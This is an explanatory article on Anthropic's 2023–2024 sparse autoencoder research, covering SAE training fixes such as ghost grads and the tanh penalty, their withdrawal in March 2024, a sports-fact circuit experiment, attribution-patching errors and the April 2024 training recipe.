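# Anthropic's March 2024 Circuits Update: Training Sparse Autoencoders and Judging Their Features

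## October 2023 to February 2024: how sparse autoencoders were trained and repaired

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the numbers inside a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. In the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team withdrew several pieces of its own advice on training SAEs and used an SAE to trace how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team had built up the withdrawn advice since October 2023, when it published its first long paper on the method.

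### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. A typical layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons. The values these parts take on while the model processes a text are called activations.

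Reading activations neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its activation alone reveals very little about what the model is processing.

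The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, each as its own direction in the space of activations, or weighted mix of neurons. With more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. But any given stretch of text involves only a few of the concepts, so the interference stays small enough for the network to function. In this literature, a feature is a direction that should stand for a single concept.

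Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models without superposition. They went as far as models in which only one neuron activates at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. In their example, every text contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires for two concepts because its loss is lower. The team gave up on building interpretable models and turned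 to extracting features from models that were already trained.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Dictionary learning is the general task of finding a set of directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct a body of data, and SAEs are one way to do it. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger algorithms partly because an SAE can handle billions of data points, and partly because they worried that a very powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

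An SAE takes in an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which is how a feature can be off. The right-hand formula is the decoder, and the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, each of length one. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets, or biases; the encoder subtracts $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input before doing anything else. Training minimises

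$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the squared term is the reconstruction error, the sum is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

For example, suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the biases at zero and $\lambda$ at 1. Activations of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1) rebuild the vector $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$ exactly, with a penalty of 7. An activation of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone also rebuilds it exactly, but with a penalty of 5, so the loss favours the description with one active feature.

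The L1 penalty also makes feature activations smaller than accurate reconstruction needs, an effect called shrinkage. If the activation on (0.6, 0.8) drops from 5 to 4.5, the rebuilt vector is (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5. The total is 4.75, lower than the total of 5 for exact reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest case, a single feature whose correct activation is 1 but whose loss, again with $\lambda = 1$, is lowest at an activation of ½.

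Researchers tolerate the L1 penalty because they cannot train directly on the quantity they care about, L0, which is the average number of features active on one token. A count changes in whole steps, so it gives the training algorithm no gradient.

### How Anthropic judged the features

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns one run with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups from its evaluations.

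They looked for a single number that would show whether a training run had succeeded but did not find one, so they judged runs in several ways.

The team tested a handful of features for specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature fires) and sensitivity (whether the feature fires when the concept is present). Both tests need an independent way of recognising the concept, so the team chose concepts that a simple formula can pick out: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share rose with the feature's activation, from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

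Sensitivity was weaker. The correlation between the Arabic feature and the formula was 0.74 across about 40 million tokens, and the feature missed, for instance, the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic feature fired. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the base64 shortfall to the formula, which also accepts hexadecimal strings that have a feature of their own. That is plausible, but it shows that the test is only as good as the formula, and most concepts have no formula. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features for being easy to check.

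An SAE is trained only on activations, so its features might reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. To rule this out, the team set the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding features at a high value made the model produce text that matched their interpretations. In a second transformer, identical except for its random starting point, the team found an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

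"Towards Monosemanticity" used blind ratings to assess typical features rather than hand-picked ones. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. He scored samples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for feature samples and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and a total of 162 features and neurons.

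Automated interpretation let the team examine more features. Claude read examples of text on which a feature fired, wrote a short explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a related test, Claude guessed which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

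The control experiment is more troubling. The team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and found that its features had a *higher* median score on activation prediction than those from the real model. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to explain. Jermyn's ratings, however, which also considered a feature's effect on the output, favoured the real model. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) similarly warns that automated scores may reward a change in SAE design for producing more single-token features at the expense of subtler ones.

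None of these tests addresses how much of the model the features cover. For that the team used loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues write as

$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $CE$ is the language model's average prediction loss, measured with its own activations, with the SAE's reconstruction of them, or with zeros in their place. The 4,096-feature run recovered 79%, and a run with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues think such percentages are overestimates, because a model with its MLP zeroed out is an especially poor baseline.

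Two projects outside Anthropic also found interpretable features with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel project, reports features that fire only on apostrophes, and separate ones for the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and in words like "don't". In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found many interpretable features, but more than half of his dictionary was close to useless.

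### Dead features and resampling

A dead feature is one that has not activated over a long stretch of training data. *A note on ghost grads* attributes this to the L1 penalty, which pushes a feature's activation down whenever it fires. Once the feature's encoder output before the ReLU is negative for every input, the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, so training can no longer change the feature's encoder weights. The feature therefore usually stays dead and wastes computation.

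Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling them. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they identified the features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss, so that badly reconstructed inputs were more likely to be chosen. They scaled this input to length one and used it as the feature's new decoder direction. For the new encoder vector, they scaled a copy to a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, so that the feature would at first fire only weakly. They then set its encoder bias to zero and reset the optimiser's stored state for all the weights they had changed.

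Resampling gave more interpretable features and a lower total loss than training without it. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

Other features were nearly dead. When the team plotted how often each feature fired, some runs showed two groups, one firing on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. The team reported informally that almost all features in the more frequent group were interpretable and almost none were in the rarer group, which they named the ultralow density cluster. The useless half of Nanda's features was a cluster of this kind. Its features had nearly identical encoder vectors, and their shared direction appeared again when he trained from a new random start. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. He could not interpret the direction, and when he forced the SAE away from it, a new cluster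 formed along another.

### Ghost grads

Anthropic wanted to apply SAEs to much larger models, but a larger share of features die in larger SAEs. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton wrote that more than half the features in very large SAEs could easily be dead, even with resampling. They proposed replacing resampling with ghost grads, an extra loss term that gives dead features a training signal to revive them. Each training step works as follows:

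1. Run the SAE as usual and compute its leftover error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
2. Run it again with the dead features only, counting as dead any feature that has not activated for 2 million tokens. In this pass an exponential function takes the place of ReLU.
3. Scale the dead features' combined output so that its length is half that of the leftover error.
4. Compute the squared difference between this output and the leftover error.
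5. Scale that number to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

In symbols, leaving out the last rescaling, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \lVert \gamma\, W_d \exp(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e)_{\text{dead}} - (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \rVert_2^2$$

with $\gamma$ as the scale factor from step 3, which training treats as a constant. The exponential is always positive and always has a positive slope, so a gradient gets through where ReLU would block it. And because the dead features' output is only half as long as its target, the gradient tends to push their encoder outputs upward, towards the point where they fire again. At the same time it turns their decoder directions towards whatever the live features fail to explain.

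Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead features, often none, and performance at least as good as resampling's for the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the computation needed to train the SAE. They thought the extra computation was worthwhile, since an SAE with half its features dead wastes just as much computation.

The same issue listed open problems for outside researchers, such as finding surprising uses of attention in real models or building a toy model that learns to store information without superposition. None of the problems was about training SAEs.

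Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and within a month that caveat proved relevant to ghost grads. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Conerly disclosed a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so that ghost grads acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but that initial experiments on larger models showed little difference, and that the team did not understand well when or why the method helped.

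Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggested a likely reason the bug helped. Step 3 fixes the total output of the dead features, however many there are, so a single dead feature receives a far larger push than one among thousands. The push a feature needs should not depend on how many others are dead. Marking every feature as dead spreads the push more thinly, which happens to reduce the problem. When the team multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of features that were dead, performance improved and the bug no longer helped.

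They rated ghost grads less highly than Anthropic did. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the original version typically recovered less loss than resampling at a given L0, and the corrected version recovered about the same amount. They kept resampling as their default. Anthropic dropped ghost grads in March 2024, after other changes to its training had removed the benefit.

Other groups kept using both methods. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) uses ghost grads, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses resampling. Later work also uses a simpler variant that trains dead features to reconstruct the leftover error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this variant to ghost grads, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses it to keep features alive.

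### Rare features, beta1 and pruning

In the February issue, Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan also gave an answer to Nanda's puzzle. They found that the ultralow density features have almost all their encoder weight on the few transformer neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary features have similar weight on those neurons, but also have large weights on others.

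They suggest that the rare features never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature fires, the gradient pushes its activation down, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The weakly active neurons are an exception because, after the encoder subtracts a bias from its input, each of them has nearly the same nonzero value on every token. A weight of the opposite sign therefore lowers the feature's activation by a nearly constant amount, and each push from the gradient strengthens this effect. These neurons are the same for all the features, so the features end up with the same direction. On this account, the direction Nanda found has no hidden meaning, and the cluster is another case of the L1 penalty killing features before they become useful.

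A separate list of improvements in that issue covered, among other things, the pruning of features and a setting named beta1. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's weights, follows a running average of recent gradients, and beta1 sets how much of the old average is kept at each step. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Anthropic advised setting beta1 to 0, so that only the current gradient determines the direction. They found that this helped slightly and adopted it. Google DeepMind's wider comparison of 0 with 0.99 found that 0 sometimes improved results and never made them worse. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, also used 0.

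Pruning means deleting features that do no useful work. To help identify them, Anthropic also recommended letting decoder directions have a length of at most one, instead of exactly one. A longer direction needs a smaller activation, which reduces the L1 penalty, so useful features tend towards full length. A useless feature gets no such benefit and can stay short. The Google DeepMind team saw two clusters of lengths, but only after adding a slight general pressure towards small weights. The clusters roughly matched how much each feature contributed to reconstruction. Performance did not change. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), from another group, gives example pruning thresholds: length below 0.99, maximum activation below 1 and firing on fewer than one token in a million. In March, Anthropic withdrew its advice on beta1, pruning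 and ghost grads.

### The tanh penalty

Dead features were one cost of the L1 penalty and shrinkage was the other. Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Trenton Bricken had come to suspect shrinkage of holding down their loss recovered, and in the February issue they described an attempt to remove it. They replaced the L1 penalty on an activation $x$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

For small $x$ this is almost exactly $Ax$, an ordinary L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. For large $x$ it levels off at $A/B$, and a larger $B$ makes it level off sooner. The penalty therefore pushes weakly active features towards zero about as hard as L1 would, but has almost no effect on strongly active ones.

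In the earlier example, with $A$ and $B$ both 1, the feature (0.6, 0.8) at activation 5 now has a penalty of just under 1, and the best activation differs from 5 by less than a thousandth. Using two active features instead gives a penalty of almost 2, so the penalty is still lower with fewer features, but it now causes almost no shrinkage.

The tanh SAEs did better on the usual measures, recovering more loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to features that fired far too often, the most frequent on more than 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range did not help, nor did small changes to the SAE's design. The team thought the L1 penalty might work partly because it pushes strong activations down. If the simplest version of that idea were right, a heavy enough tanh penalty would also remove the over-frequent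 features, but it did not. The team set the approach aside, though Anthropic later returned to a tanh penalty.

This result is a problem for comparing SAEs by L0 and loss recovered, because both clearly improved while the features got worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite it as a reason not to rely on those two numbers alone. Their remedy for shrinkage, from April 2024, splits the encoder into a part that decides whether a feature is active and a part that sets its strength, and penalises only the first. It needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction, and raters in a small double-blind study found its features about as interpretable as ordinary ones. Shrinkage can therefore be removed without ruining the features. However, the penalty on the first part keeps growing with the strength of its signal, whereas the tanh penalty levels off, so strong activations may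 still need some downward pressure.

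## March 2024: the withdrawn training fixes and the sports-fact experiment

The March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* has three parts. Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan withdrew the training advice in a few sentences. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones described the sports-fact experiment, and Batson, Chen, Nicholas Turner and Adam Pearce reviewed recent work by other groups. The issue is as informal as the earlier ones, with no training curves or comparisons of SAEs. Unlike the January issue, it has no list of open problems.

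### Why the fixes no longer helped

After recommending the fixes, Templeton and his co-authors made other changes to their training, including bug fixes, that lowered the training loss. With those changes, the recommended fixes no longer made a meaningful difference. Correction notices in Anthropic's January and February issues list the affected recommendations as ghost grads, pruning and the beta1 setting. Templeton and his co-authors did not describe the new changes, but promised to publish them after further vetting.

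So the fixes may well have worked when the team recommended them. Ghost grads, for example, can only help while many features are dying, and in the next recipe Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread site, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. But the evidence for the withdrawal is thin. Templeton and his co-authors mention lower training losses but not whether the features became easier to interpret, and results with the tanh penalty a month earlier had shown that the loss can fall without making features easier to interpret.

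In tests from April, Google DeepMind found ghost grads no better than resampling, even after rescaling. The tests covered models from the one-layer GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B, and SAEs on MLP neuron activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Resampling did comparatively better on neuron activations, and ghost grads did comparatively better on MLP outputs. This surprised the team because the outputs are only a linear transformation of the activations plus a constant. They suspected that they had not tuned the settings well enough for each case.

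The team also simplified the method by leaving out the step that scales the ghost loss to the size of the reconstruction loss, which made little difference. Training occasionally diverged when a feature marked as dead fired strongly, because the exponential function turned its activation into an enormous number. Capping the exponential at one solved this. They estimated the extra computation at 50% per training step, about half of Anthropic's estimate.

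In the Google DeepMind team's beta1 tests, removing the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input made results slightly worse when beta1 was 0.99 and made almost no difference when it was 0. This fits Anthropic's explanation that changes elsewhere had made the old fixes redundant. The team knew that Anthropic had reversed its position on beta1 but kept its own setting at 0.

### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

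A circuit is a set of model components that together produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers usually assemble hundreds or thousands of prompts that show the behaviour, then disable or replace components one at a time. Batson, Chen and Jones wanted a quicker way to start. They reasoned that because an SAE's features reflect a wide range of text, a single prompt might suggest which features matter, and they could then use other text to work out what those features mean.

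They tried this on a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Nanda's team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football (the March issue lists tennis instead of football). Each prompt began with a golfer as an example, and the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

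Nanda and colleagues found that the model works in three stages:

1. Layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the name on its last token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete and add facts such as the sport to that token's residual stream.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

By layer 6, a linear classifier could read the correct sport from the last name token about 90% of the time. One head in layer 16 was especially important for the third stage. When the team replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

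Batson, Chen and Jones used a different model with 18 layers, and an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 9. The SAE had about 256 features for each dimension of the residual stream, a ratio called the expansion factor. If the three-stage account held for this model too, the sport should already be present on the token " Jordan" at layer 9, and the SAE should have a feature for it.

### The attribution score

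To find that feature, they gave each feature an attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much it contributes to a chosen output. They chose the model's logit for " basketball" minus its logit for " golf", where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Subtracting the golf logit filters out features that make every sport more likely.

Let $M$ be this difference and $\mathbf{x}$ the residual stream at layer 9 on the token " Jordan". Removing feature $i$ means subtracting its activation $f_i$ times its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ from $\mathbf{x}$. If $M$ were a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$, its gradient would give the effect exactly. In general it gives an approximation:

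$$M(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i) \approx M(\mathbf{x}) - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M$$

The attribution score is the estimated drop in $M$:

$$\text{attr}_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M$$

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, and each feature's score then takes one dot product. Measuring the drops exactly would require rerunning the later layers once for every active feature.

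Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8).

| Invented feature | Activation | Direction | Direction · gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 5 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Surname | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sport in general | 10 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

The general sport feature is the most active of the three, but its score is zero because it raises the logits for basketball and golf equally.

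### Sports features, surnames and attention heads

For Michael Jordan, one feature clearly had the highest score, and the texts that activated it most strongly contained words such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The top feature for Babe Ruth activated on baseball text ("Dodgers", "Orioles"), and the one for Serena Williams on tennis text ("WTA"). Since an SAE feature is active whenever a linear function of the residual stream is above zero, each of these features is already a linear detector for its sport. Batson and his co-authors found each one using a single prompt.

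Other high-scoring features responded to the ends of names, one to "Judas Priest", another to "John Cena" and a third to "Carl Jung". These features had sizeable scores for Jordan and Ruth, but not for Williams. The three researchers guessed that the model links tennis to the first name "Serena" alone, but needs the full name for the other two athletes.

They tested this by replacing the surnames of a few athletes with "Smith", producing prompts like "Fact: Serena Smith plays the sport of". The model still predicted the original sport in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had scored low on the original prompt. Where the feature had scored high, the replacement damaged the prediction. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the scores are informative about the model's behaviour, because the test involves no gradients. However, it changes the whole surname, so it cannot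 isolate the "Judas Priest" feature's effect.

Finally, they looked for the attention heads that carry the sport to the end of the sentence. What a head writes when it attends to a token depends on a matrix called OV. They multiplied a feature's direction by each head's OV matrix, normalised the result and converted it into logits using the model's output matrix $U$:

$$U\,\text{norm}(OV\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

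Many heads turned the basketball feature into a higher logit for basketball than for golf. The top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14, and the words they promoted most included "basket" and "NBA". The same heads promoted baseball words for the baseball feature and tennis words for the tennis feature. This calculation shows what a head would write if it attended to the athlete's name, but not how strongly it attends to the name on a given prompt.

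The result agrees with the third stage that Nanda and colleagues had identified, although they found one dominant head. Several other important heads in Pythia-2.8B got much of their effect by reading that head's output. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a more distributed process, in which the contributions of several independent mechanisms add up to the correct answer. Batson and his co-authors compare their heads with both studies.

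The two sports experiments differ greatly in how much they establish. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the model and measured how often the simplified version still gave the correct sport. Batson, Chen and Jones used three main prompts and a handful of altered names, and did not report removing the basketball feature and rerunning the model. They presented the exercise as a way to "kickstart" circuit analysis, and the evidence supports that modest claim. But they already knew what to look for from *Fact Finding*, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on a behaviour that nobody has explained. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a separate paper from the same month, also builds circuits out of SAE features, with the stated aim of discovering mechanisms that researchers did not anticipate.

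### When the gradient estimate fails

The attribution score is a version of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation, usually with its value on a different prompt, and rerun the rest of the model. This is reliable but slow because each activation needs its own run, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements with two forward passes and one backward pass.

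The March issue discusses a study of when this shortcut goes wrong. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared the estimates with true patching effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried, but it sometimes missed important components, for two reasons.

The first is saturation. An attention head divides its attention among tokens using a function called softmax. When almost all the attention is on one token, softmax is nearly flat, so its gradient is close to zero even if a large change to the input would redirect the attention completely. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

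The other problem is cancellation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. The remedy was to repeat the estimate, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero to break up the cancellation, and then average the absolute values of the results.

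Kramár and colleagues advise using the estimates to choose candidates and then patching the top ones to check them. This exposes components that scored too high, but not those that scored too low. In the sports experiment, the top basketball feature is therefore a safer finding than any claim to have found all the features involved. Checking the top features would have taken fairly little compute, because only a small fraction of an SAE's features are active on any one token.

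Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change. For example, the score of 4 for the invented basketball feature above assumes that $M$ falls by 0.8 for every unit of activation removed. If that rate dropped steadily from 0.8 to 0.3 as the activation went from 5 to 0, it would average 0.55, and $M$ would actually fall by only 2.75.

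Zhang and Wang estimate this curvature with one extra backward pass. Dividing the resulting correction by the original estimate gives a reliability score, here 1.25 / 4, or about 0.3. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Corrections based only on the curvature at the component itself made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang have not measured the error for SAE features.

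Even exact removal can understate a component's role, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some of this self-repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Model components often push towards the same prediction, so removing one tends to make the residual stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what the other components have written. For an attention head in the last layer, the change in the correct token's logit is

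$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after removal, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in what the head itself contributes to the logit. Take an invented case with a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

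On the 2% of tokens where a head contributed most, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of its contribution, on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because self-repair varied widely from token to token. They also argue that even large errors in components' estimated effects rarely change which ones belong in a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest.

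### Numbers and inspection

The March issue also shows how Anthropic's researchers judged SAEs at the time. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a small transformer that plays Othello. They found features for the state of individual squares and traced how earlier features combine to produce later ones. Their SAEs had almost no reconstruction error, but the average L0 was between about 60 and 100, which is high for activation vectors with only 128 dimensions.

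Batson, Turner, Chen and Pearce said that, in their experience, SAEs like these tend to be polysemantic at low activations. Low reconstruction error is weak evidence here, because any 128 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector in a 128-dimensional space. The reviewers asked for sparser SAEs and for the specificity and sensitivity tests that Bricken and colleagues used on their Arabic feature.

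The update also includes a suggestion from *Towards a Mathematical Framework of Computation in Superposition*, a theoretical work on how networks could compute with many overlapping features, to use an activation function with a threshold. A ReLU lets through any positive interference between features, whereas a threshold would round small values down to zero. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove them too, but it also weakens strong activations. With a bias of −0.5, interference of 0.3 becomes 0, but a genuine activation of 5 becomes 4.5. A threshold at 0.5 would leave the 5 unchanged. JumpReLU, a later SAE design, uses such a threshold.

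Loss recovered had another problem besides its weak baseline. Google DeepMind's team pointed out that zeroing activations raises the loss much more in some parts of a model than in others. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.1 recovers 50% where zeroing raises it by 0.2, but 99% where zeroing raises it by 10. For larger models, the team reported the increase in loss directly, though they were not fully satisfied with that measure either.

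In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an Anthropic essay dated 8 March 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn make a general case against relying on such numbers. A summary statistic discards most of the information in the data, which is safe only if researchers know that it tracks what they care about. In interpretability they usually don't know this, and measuring the wrong quantity carefully does not help. Olah and Jermyn give the tanh penalty as an example from their own team. They add that a single number can help decide between a few known hypotheses, but is a poor guide when nobody knows which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have tested for nuclear fusion, because nobody knew about it.

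Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring method. One example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. The cells would have been a real discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first and left them out. But they concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and that researchers have to rule out other sources of the pattern. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce detailed pictures, but most of the detail comes from the image itself.

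That warning applies to the basketball feature. Texts about basketball share a vocabulary, so an SAE could group them whether or not the model uses the grouping. Bricken and colleagues had obtained easily explained features even from a model with shuffled weights. The behavior of the attention heads is harder to explain this way. The SAE did not train on their output, because they come after layer 9, and the same heads turned three different sports features into words for the matching sports.

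## April and May 2024: the new training recipe and Claude 3 Sonnet

In the April issue of *Circuits Updates*, Tom Conerly, Templeton, Bricken, Marcus and Henighan of Anthropic gave the details promised in March, including a full recipe for training SAEs. In May the team published the results of using it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than the ones in its earlier experiments.

### The April recipe

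The team considered a change to the loss function its most important improvement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{d,i}$ is the decoder column of feature $i$, and $\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$ is its length (norm). The 2023 recipe held every column at length one. The new recipe lets columns take any length but, in the penalty, multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its column.

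Without this factor, training could lower the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 and a decoder column of (0.6, 0.8) contributes (3, 4) to the reconstruction. If training divides the activation by ten and multiplies the column by ten, the feature still contributes (3, 4), now as 0.5 times (6, 8). The plain L1 penalty would fall from 5 to 0.5, but the penalty with the decoder norm included would stay at 5, since the column's norm is now 10 and 0.5 × 10 = 5.

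For the same reason, rescaling a finished SAE so that its decoder columns have length one doesn't change its output or its loss. The team does this after training to simplify its analysis. The new encoder also no longer subtracts the decoder bias from its input, but its own bias can compensate. So neither change lets an SAE express anything it could not express before. If these changes lower the loss, it must be because they make good solutions easier to reach in training, and the team did not explain why they would.

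Before training, the team shuffles the activation vectors and multiplies them all by one constant, so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions. This scaling gives $\lambda$ the same meaning in different models. Otherwise, a model with activations twice as large would have four times the squared error but only twice the penalty. The biases start at zero, and the decoder columns start in random directions with a fixed length, for which 0.1 is usually reasonable. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detects the direction it writes.

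The recipe uses the Adam optimiser with beta2 set to 0.999 and beta1 set to 0.9, where the withdrawn advice had set beta1 to 0. A default run has 200,000 steps, each on 2,048 or 4,096 vectors. The learning rate is 0.00005 until the last 20% of training, when it falls linearly to zero. The team caps the length of the gradient at 1. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises from zero to its final value (5 by default) over the first 5% of steps.

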